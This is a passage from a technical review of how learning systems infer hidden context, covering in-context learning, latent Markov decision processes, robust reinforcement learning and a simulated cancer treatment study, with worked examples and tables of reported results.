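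Recovery also depended on the order of training. The sequential model trained on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones. The mixed model trained on linear functions and then on both, while the random model trained on both throughout. After a switch from linear to quadratic examples, the sequential model recovered fastest and the random model slowest. After many linear examples, additional quadratic ones barely helped the random model.

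The sequential model did much worse when the prompt switched from quadratic to linear examples. Rød and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since the second half of its training contained no linear functions. Its quick recovery in the other direction may therefore come more from a strong bias toward quadratic functions than from an ability to detect switches. The mixed and random models performed about equally well in both directions, but the mixed model recovered better after long initial runs.

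Some interference is reasonable for a model that has only seen prompts with one task each. The experiments do not include an ideal predictor that also assumes one task per prompt, so we cannot tell how much of the error comes from that assumption and how much from poor inference. A small number of linear examples even reduced the sequential model's error when very few quadratic examples followed the switch.

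### Tasks outside the pretraining distribution

More examples may not help if the prompt's task never occurred in training. In the two-task example, suppose a new task gives the label opposite to the color 80% of the time. When shape and color differ, the label then agrees with shape in 80% of the images. When they match, the label doesn't help distinguish the two known tasks. The posterior therefore concentrates on the shape task as examples accumulate. But predicting from shape is correct for 80% of the images where shape and color differ and only 20% where they match, so overall accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

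If the task is only rare in training, better training can remove most of the problem. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, bound the excess error when tasks come from a distribution $\pi$ in training and $\mu$ at test time:

$$\text{excess error}\le 4R\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\big)\,\mathcal{E}}+2B_\mu.$$

$R$ limits the size of the true values, and $\mathcal{E}$ is how far the model's expected squared error on the training distribution exceeds the ideal predictor's. $B_\mu$ is the ideal predictor's own error on the test tasks. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)$ grows as the test distribution concentrates on tasks that are rare in training. If every test prompt uses the same task, and that task makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training prompts, $\chi^2+1$ equals $1/\alpha$, so a share of 1% multiplies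 the first term by 10.

Ma and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large transformer with enough training data can make the first term as small as desired. This protects the worst task in the training mixture, but if a task is absent from the mixture, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how different the training and test tasks are. This distance can remain finite for tasks that never occurred in training, though the guarantee weakens as they become less similar to the training tasks.

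Transformers can sometimes outperform the ideal predictor for their training distribution on new tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025), each task is a linear function of ten inputs, described by a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training directions all lie within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, and the test includes directions almost opposite to the fixed one. Each full prompt has 50 examples.

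Models trained with $\phi$ below about 120° did well only near their training directions. Those trained with larger $\phi$ did well in every direction, including directions absent from training. With noisy labels, the threshold was about 135°. When $\phi$ is 120°, even the training task nearest to a direction at 175° has a squared error of about 0.85. Given many examples, the ideal predictor can do little better than choose that task, so the transformers had learned a more general method than their training required.

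An angle of 120° covers about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions, so the untrained region is small. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, yet the threshold is still near 120°, which suggests the result does not depend on the size of the untrained region alone. Models with two, three and ten layers had similar thresholds. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in classification and nonlinear regression, though in one nonlinear version the threshold was about 60°.

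The number of distinct training tasks, which the researchers varied from 4 to 2,048, also matters. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks from the training region. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region handled new tasks there but not elsewhere, and only those trained on many varied tasks handled the whole space. However, varied training has a drawback. When the prompt was short and its task came from the training region, models trained on a narrow region beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, because their training on a narrower range of tasks made up for the missing examples.

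Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find a related trade-off. Heavier-tailed distributions, in which unusual tasks are less rare, improve the selection of the right task under distribution shift but harm generalization when training data are limited. At five units from the center, a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has about 2,800 times the density of a standard bell curve, so fewer examples can outweigh the prior against an unusual task. But a small training set contains few such tasks, and these vary greatly from sample to sample.

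### Latent tasks and sources in language models

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large language model, because its training text contains a vast number of unlabeled tasks. The evidence that it infers tasks is therefore less direct. Ma and colleagues note that language models can learn to match subfields to fields from two examples, but usually need more to learn a rule that multiplies the position of a word's first letter in the alphabet by the word's length and adds one, so that "Cat" becomes 10. An ideal predictor would also need more examples for an unusual rule, but a model might instead struggle because the calculation is harder.

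Experiments with wrong labels show a clearer difference between language models and small models trained on a single problem. When Chaudhry and Gadkari shuffled the labels, their transformer's accuracy fell to 49.6%, which is chance. Rød and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Min and colleagues in which random labels often reduced language models' performance only modestly on classification and multiple-choice questions. This may be because the inputs and format already identify a familiar task. A list of film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" suggests sentiment classification even if half the marks are wrong. Such strong expectations would also make it harder for a model to follow a prompt that deliberately used the labels in an unfamiliar way.

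Interference occurs in language models too. Rød and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Coleman and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, short stories with questions. The model could answer perfectly when given one story at a time. With eight stories in one prompt, its accuracy fell to about 75%. Summarizing the earlier stories did not help, but removing the oldest ones kept performance stable.

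The source of a document is another latent context in language modeling. A developer can record it by placing a tag, such as the name of a website, before each training document. A model without the tag has to infer the source from the text. If $s$ is the source and $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ are the words, the total benefit of the tag to an ideal predictor is

$$\sum_{t=1}^n\big[H(x_t\mid x_{<t})-H(x_t\mid x_{<t},s)\big]=I(x_1,\ldots,x_n;s)\le H(s).$$

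With 1,024 equally common sources, a source tag supplies at most 10 bits of information about the whole document, however long it is. If tags reduced a real model's loss on a document by more than that, they would have to be making the text easier to learn. Tagging every document could also leave the model poorly prepared for untagged text, because training would not reward it for inferring the source. Leaving some documents untagged would avoid this.

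The same reasoning, including the role of the base rate, applies to other unstated facts, such as an author's profession or whether an exchange is a test. Suppose a certain phrase is 50 times as common in tests as in ordinary exchanges. In a benchmark where half the exchanges are tests, an exchange with that phrase has a 98% probability of being one. If only one exchange in 1,000 is a test, the probability is about 5%. A model that still assumed in ordinary use that half of exchanges were tests would mistake many real requests for tests.

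## Inferring the context while making decisions

When the context is hidden, an action brings a reward or a loss and also changes what the decision-maker knows about the context. For example, a doctor's choice of treatment affects how the patient responds, and the response helps the doctor infer what kind of patient this is. A model that labels images, in contrast, has no influence on the images it receives next.

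### Latent Markov decision processes

The standard model of repeated decisions is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, an agent observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. An *episode* lasts $H$ steps, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy can therefore ignore how the agent reached its current state.

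A *latent MDP* consists of $M$ MDPs that share the same states and actions. At the start of each episode, chance selects MDP $m$ with probability $w_m$, and the agent is not told which one. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, give the example of a robot that moves around a city without weather sensors, although the weather affects the pavement. The usual goal is to maximize the average total reward,

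$$\max_\pi \sum_{m=1}^M w_m\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_m\Big[\sum_{t=1}^H r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. An agent concerned with the worst context would replace the weighted sum with the minimum over $m$.

The agent can keep track of the context with Bayes' rule. If $b_t(m)$ is its probability for context $m$, and it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, then

$$b_{t+1}(m)\ \propto\ b_t(m)\,P_m(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

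The best policy depends on history. A robot that has slipped twice on the way to a corner should drive more slowly from there than one that has not slipped, even though both are in the same state. The current state and the posterior over contexts together contain everything in the history that matters for future rewards.

A policy that uses only the current state can do much worse than one that also uses the history. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) note in *RL for Latent MDPs* that the best such policy earns at least $1/M$ of the optimum, which is a weak guarantee when there are many contexts. One way to reach that bound is to use the best policy for whichever context contributes most to the average, but that policy may earn nothing in the others. Finding the best history-dependent policy, however, is PSPACE-hard even when all $M$ processes are known exactly, so an efficient general algorithm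 almost certainly doesn't exist.

### An example with a probe and a commitment

Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, A and B. The agent can run a probe that succeeds with probability 0.6 in context A and 0.4 in context B. It must eventually choose between action A, which gives a reward of 1 in context A and −3 in context B, and a safe action that always gives 0.3. If $p$ is the posterior probability of context A, action A has an expected reward of $p-3(1-p)=4p-3$, which exceeds 0.3 only if $p$ is above 0.825.

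Each success multiplies the odds of context A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. With three more successes than failures, $p$ is 77%, and with four more it is 83.5%. The agent therefore needs a lead of four successes before action A is the better choice. The table shows the results when the agent runs a fixed number of free probes and then chooses the action with the higher expected payoff.

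| Number of probes | Average payoff | Payoff in context A | Payoff in context B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.303 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.544 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.619 | 0.97 | 0.27 |

The probes have no payoff of their own, but making 100 of them doubles the average payoff. Someone who knew the context would get an average payoff of 0.65. Three probes add nothing, because no result could change the decision. Four add only 0.003, so they would not be worth making if each reduced the payoff by even 0.001.

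The threshold of 0.825 applies to an agent that must decide immediately. If the agent can keep probing without penalty, it should wait for stronger evidence. Suppose it takes action A as soon as successes outnumber failures by four, and the safe action if that never happens. In context B, it would mistakenly take action A about 20% of the time, and its average payoff would be 0.32. Waiting for a lead of seven would reduce the mistakes to 6% and raise the average payoff to 0.55.

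An agent that maximizes its payoff in the worst context always takes the safe action, however many probes it has. Any series of probe results can occur in both contexts, so a policy that sometimes takes action A in context A also sometimes takes it in context B, where its payoff then falls below 0.3. The same agent would probe if there were also an action B that paid 1 in context B and −3 in context A, because with 50 probes it could earn about 0.79 in either context.

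### How different the contexts must be

The example assumes that the agent knows how each context behaves. If it has to learn this from experience, the task can become practically impossible. Kwon and colleagues prove that some latent MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions require at least on the order of

$$\left(\frac{SA}{M}\right)^M\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. The number grows exponentially with the number of contexts.

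Their hard case works like a combination lock. The code is a sequence of $M$ actions that earns a reward only in context 1. In that context, a correct action leads to the next stage and a wrong one leads to a dead end. At each stage before the last, a different context swaps these outcomes. Any action therefore leads to the dead end in exactly one of the remaining contexts, so correct and wrong actions look the same when averaged over episodes. With ten actions and six contexts, the agent has to search through a million codes, and the correct one earns a reward in only one episode out of six.

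The problem is hard because the agent isn't told which context it is in. If it were told after each episode, it could work out the code one action at a time. Kwon and colleagues prove that revealing the context, even after the episode ends, reduces the number of episodes needed from exponential to polynomial.

Without labels, the agent can try to infer the context from the whole episode. This is possible if the contexts are sufficiently different. Kwon and colleagues call them *δ-strongly separated* if, for every state, every action and every pair of contexts $m\neq l$,

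$$\sum_{s',r}\big|P_m(s',r\mid s,a)-P_l(s',r\mid s,a)\big|\ \ge\ \delta.$$

The probe has a separation of 0.4, because the probabilities of success and failure each differ by 0.2. The paper's guarantee also requires a roughly correct initial model and episodes whose length grows with $1/\delta^4$.

Chen and colleagues later found almost exactly how long the episodes must be. They define $\delta$ by the total variation distance, which is half the sum above. Any algorithm that learns all strongly separated latent MDPs from a polynomial number of episodes needs episodes of length at least on the order of

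$$\frac{\log(M/\epsilon)}{\delta^2}.$$

Their algorithm needs episodes only slightly longer than this, and no initial model. At about this length, the context can be inferred from the history with an error probability of at most $\epsilon$. Halving the separation therefore makes the required episode about four times as long. In the probe example, choosing the context that most results suggest is 99% reliable after about 130 probes. With success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, it would take about 540.

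When contexts are hard to tell apart, short episodes may not allow efficient learning, even if there are many of them. If two contexts respond almost identically to every action, confusing them usually does little harm in a short episode. Confusion is dangerous when contexts look alike under safe actions but differ greatly under a risky one. In the probe example, a single use of action A would reveal the context, but it could result in a loss of 3.

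Strong separation requires every action to be informative in every state, which is often unrealistic. Chen and colleagues show that it is enough for the histories from any two contexts to grow sufficiently different under every policy. If the histories grow different enough only under the best policy, learning requires further assumptions, because the agent doesn't know that policy at the start.

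Kwon and colleagues tested their algorithm on random problems with 7 contexts, 15 states, 3 actions and 30 steps per episode. Starting from a good initial model, it did as well with inferred contexts as with contexts revealed after each episode. Starting from a poor one, it could settle on wrong contexts and a worse policy. As the contexts became more similar, the estimated model took longer to converge, but the policy still improved steadily. A separate procedure for finding the initial model used a million short episodes and 5,000 longer ones on a smaller problem with three contexts. It failed when $\delta$ was below 0.2.

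### Recovering a changing context from short stretches of data

In a latent MDP, the context stays the same for a whole episode. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-Diffuser*, study contexts that change along the way, such as the wind acting on a robot. Let $x_t$ be what the agent records at step $t$, such as the state and action, and let $c_t$ be the context. Their theorem states that four consecutive records are enough to identify the posterior

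$$p(c_t\mid x_{t-2},x_{t-1},x_t,x_{t+1})$$

up to an invertible relabeling of the contexts. It makes three assumptions:

- The next record and context depend only on the current ones, not on anything earlier.
- The records vary enough to carry the information. For example, different probability distributions over the current context must lead to different distributions of the next record. With a yes-or-no record and three contexts, this is impossible.
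- Any two contexts must differ in how strongly one record depends on the previous one.

The third assumption uses a ratio built from two possible values of the current record, $x_t$ and $\bar x_t$, and two of the previous one, $x_{t-1}$ and $\bar x_{t-1}$:

$$k(c)=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},c)\;p(\bar x_t\mid \bar x_{t-1},c)}{p(\bar x_t\mid x_{t-1},c)\;p(x_t\mid \bar x_{t-1},c)}.$$

For any two contexts, $k$ must differ for some choice of these values. Feng and colleagues call the assumptions mild and report that they held in simulated robot data with changing wind. But the probe example violates the third assumption, because successive probe results are independent given the context, so $k$ is 1 in both contexts even though the success rates differ. The assumptions are sufficient for recovery but not necessary. The three-observation theorem for hidden Markov models covers systems in which each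 observation depends only on the current hidden state.

As with the bags of coins, we can identify the posterior and still be uncertain about the context in a particular case. In the probe example, three successes in four results give context A a probability of only 69%, even if we know both success rates exactly.

The agent has to act before it can observe $x_{t+1}$, one of the four records. Ada-Diffuser, the method in the paper, therefore generates a rough prediction of the next steps, uses it to update the inferred context, and refines the prediction. On a simulated running robot with changing wind, the researchers measured how well a linear readout could recover the wind from the inferred context. The squared error was 0.18 with predicted future records and 0.12 with the true ones. Without the refinement, it was 0.28.

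Better inference went along with higher rewards. The robot's average reward was −73.5 with the full method and −103.5 without any inferred context. When the researchers stopped training the context network after the first 10% of training, the reward was −110.4, so a poorly inferred context was no better than none. These averages do not show how the robot performed in the most difficult wind.

### Using the most likely context or the full probabilities

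An agent can act on a single best guess of the context or on a set of probabilities over the possible contexts. *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023) compares the two in a simulated phone app that encourages people to walk. The hidden context is whether the person is stressed, which changes at random between time steps. The app can send no message, a general message, or a message tailored to one of the two contexts. A general message adds up to 50 walking steps, a correctly tailored one up to 200, and a wrongly tailored one none.

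Wrong messages also do delayed harm. Each one raises the person's risk of disengagement by 0.4, and the person abandons the app when the risk reaches 1. A general or correctly tailored message lowers the risk by a tenth of its current value. After two wrong messages in a row, the app must send three general or correctly tailored messages before it can send another wrong one without losing the person. All messages become less effective if the app sends them too often.

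The app infers stress from a noisy sensor reading. By changing the noise, the researchers varied how often the most likely context was wrong, from 0% to about 40% of the time. They trained two standard kinds of agent: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of each action directly. When the agents used the most likely context as input, their total reward fell quickly as the error rate increased. At 40% error, it was about half of what they received with the true context.

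The next table shows how much more the agents earned per episode when they received the probabilities instead. For comparison, DQN earned about 3,000 when it was given the true context.

| Error of the best guess | Gain for DQN | Gain for REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 483 | 282 |
| 17% | 763 | 515 |
| 27% | 518 | 220 |
| 31% | 320 | 99 |
| 41% | 51 | −26 |

The gains were statistically significant up to an error of 31%, though each comparison used only three training runs. When REINFORCE received probabilities, it sent fewer tailored messages in uncertain cases and often sent none. When it received only the best guess, it could not distinguish a 51% guess from a 99% one, so it sent more tailored messages in uncertain cases and more people abandoned the app.

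The gain is largest at moderate error rates. When the sensor is perfect, the best guess is as informative as the probabilities. When it is very noisy, the probabilities are nearly always close to 50%, so there are few confident cases to pick out. The simulation's formulas imply that one context has a probability above 75% in about 70% of steps at a 17% error rate, but in only about 3% at a 40% error rate.

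The simulation gives the probabilities an advantage because it computes them from the correct model of the sensor. A real stress detector may be overconfident, and an agent that relies on its probabilities could then send tailored messages too often.

### How context errors affect the estimated value of a policy

A mistake about the context affects every later step of a prediction. Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026) bound the total effect in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*. In *offline meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from recorded data on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The paper's agent summarizes a few transitions from the current task in a vector $z$, which acts as the inferred context. A learned model uses $z$ to predict rewards and future states.

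The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the difference between the true value and the value computed from the learned model is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon^P.$$

Here $\epsilon^R$ is the error in predicted rewards and $\epsilon^P$ the error in predicted transitions. Each is a sum of three terms:

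$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{abs}}+\epsilon_{\text{model}}+\epsilon_{\text{task}}.$$

The first term covers information lost when the agent compresses the state, and the second covers errors the model would make even if it were given the true task. The third is the error from using the inferred context $z$ in place of the true task, which a more accurate model does not reduce.

The task-inference term measures differences in predicted rewards and transitions, so confusing two tasks that behave identically adds nothing to it. But even small differences can make the bound large over a long horizon. Suppose the only error is a task-inference error of 0.01 in the transitions, and $R_{\max}=1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 0.9 and the maximum possible value is 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 99 and the maximum is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The actual error may be much smaller,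 since the bound is calculated as if every mistake pushed the value in the same direction.

The bound holds for each task separately, so it also holds for the worst one. However, it limits the error in estimating a policy's value, not the reward lost by choosing a worse policy.

### Protection against a wrong posterior

Averaging over the posterior gives the best expected result only if the posterior is correct. An agent can instead consider a set of plausible posteriors and choose the action that does best under the least favorable one. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, use this approach to avoid the excessive caution of assuming the worst context. Their example is a self-driving car that always assumes other drivers are aggressive, so it waits until the road is completely clear and blocks traffic,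 even when they have behaved politely.

For a single decision, the rule is

$$\max_a\ \min_{\hat b\,:\,|\hat b(z)-b(z)|\le\xi\ \text{for all } z}\ \sum_z \hat b(z)\,u(a,z),$$

where $b$ is the agent's posterior, $u(a,z)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in context $z$, and $\xi$ is the largest error the agent allows for in each probability. Setting $\xi=0$ gives the ordinary average. A large enough $\xi$ allows any posterior, which amounts to assuming the worst context. The table applies each rule to the probe example, for an agent that must decide now.

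| Decision rule | Lead of successes needed for action A |
|---|---|
| Act on the more likely context | 1 |
| Average over the posterior | 4 |
| Worst posterior within 0.05 | 5 |
| Worst posterior within 0.13 | 8 |
| Worst posterior within 0.175 or more | Never |
| Worst context | Never |

Acting on the more likely context is the riskiest rule. After a single success, context A has a probability of 60%, and action A has an expected payoff of −0.6. Averaging avoids this mistake as long as the probe has success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. If the true rates are 0.55 and 0.45 but the agent doesn't know this, then with a lead of four it computes a posterior of 83.5% when the correct value is 69%, and action A has an expected payoff of −0.24. The correct threshold at these rates is a lead of eight, which the agent would require if it allowed for an error of 0.13. Allowing for an error of only 0.05 would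 not protect it.

When an agent makes many decisions, an error in its posterior at one step can be related to errors at later steps. Xu and colleagues assume that the least favorable posterior can be chosen separately for each posterior the agent may reach. Standard methods can then solve the problem by working backward from later decisions to earlier ones. But the assumption also prepares the agent for combinations of errors that no single mistake in its model could produce, so its policy may be too cautious.

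Their method also sorts tasks into groups and applies the uncertainty to the groups instead of the individual tasks. Suppose four tasks are equally likely, and an action has payoffs of 4 and 0 in the first group's two tasks and 3 and 1 in the second's. Both groups average 2, so the lowest expected payoff is 2 even if the group probabilities are wrong. If each task's probability could be off by 0.1, the lowest expected payoff would be 1.4.

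Grouping makes the agent less cautious because it treats the mix of tasks within each group as known. If that mix is wrong, the method offers no protection, and the group's average still hides the task with a reward of 0. In supervised learning, merging groups hides failures in the same way.

Xu and colleagues train their agents by adding disturbances to the stored posteriors. They report that in simulated control tasks and a football game, these agents performed better with noisy posteriors than agents trained with classic robust methods.

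### The price of caution in a treatment simulation

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much caution reduces performance in a medical simulation. They study when to pause and resume a drug for advanced prostate cancer. The drug suppresses sensitive cancer cells but not resistant ones. Continuous treatment removes the sensitive cells, which would otherwise compete with the resistant ones for nutrients and space. Pausing the drug lets the sensitive cells recover and hold back the resistant ones.

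The hidden context is the patient, described by the initial numbers of both kinds of cell and by two parameters for competition and growth. The doctor sees only a blood marker, PSA, which reflects the total number of cancer cells. One PSA reading relative to the starting level does not show how many cells are resistant, but how PSA responds to treatment gives some information about this. The best policy therefore depends on the whole history, so the researchers train a network with memory to choose the treatment each month.

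They compare three ways of training this network. The first uses the simulated disease exactly as the researchers model it. The second adds random errors of up to about 20% to the PSA readings. The third trains against an adversary that can change the competition and growth parameters in some months. AT50, a simple rule from a clinical trial, pauses the drug when PSA falls below half its starting value and resumes it when PSA returns to that value. The table gives the average number of months before the cancer progresses. For the third kind of training, it shows the version where the adversary controls a quarter of the months.

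| Policy | Disease as modeled | Parameters vary at random | Adversary controls a quarter of months | Errors in PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the disease as modeled | 50.35 | 45.74 | 39.12 | 32.96 |
| Trained against an adversary | 48.77 | 53.31 | 46.57 | 38.65 |
| Trained with PSA errors | 45.94 | Below 53.31 | Below 46.57 | 44.49 |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 19.04 | 17.92 | 16.46 |
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 16.11 | 15.68 | 15.81 |

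If the disease behaves as modeled, protection against changing parameters reduces the result only slightly. The three policies trained against weaker or stronger adversaries reached between 48.13 and 48.77 months, 3% to 4% less than the 50.35 months of the policy without protection. Protection against PSA errors loses more, about 4.4 months or 9%, when there are no such errors, but adds 11.5 months when they occur. If either all readings have these errors or none do, training with errors gives the better average when the probability of errors exceeds about 28%.

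Caution reduces the average much less here than in the probe example, where the agent that assumes the worst context loses more than half of the attainable average. The protected treatment policies still adapt to each patient's history, whereas the cautious agent in the probe example never acts on what it learns.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from preparing for the worst case. The policy trained against an adversary was 7.6 months ahead even when the parameters varied at random with no adversary, so training on varied parameters may explain much of the improvement. Training a policy on random variation alone would have separated the two effects, but Xie and colleagues did not do this.

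A policy that does well on average can still harm some patients. Xie and colleagues count a patient as harmed if the cancer progresses more than three months earlier than it would under continuous treatment. When the disease behaved as modeled, the unprotected policy harmed 0.2% of patients and AT50 harmed 28.4%. With errors in PSA, the unprotected policy harmed 14.4%, while the policy trained with such errors harmed 2.0%. When an adversary chose the parameters every month, the unprotected policy harmed 29.1%, while the policies trained against an adversary harmed less than 1%.

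All of these results come from a simulator fitted to the records of 32 patients. The adversary can change two parameters but not the equations for how the cells compete. If real tumors follow different equations, the policies could do harm that none of these tests would reveal.
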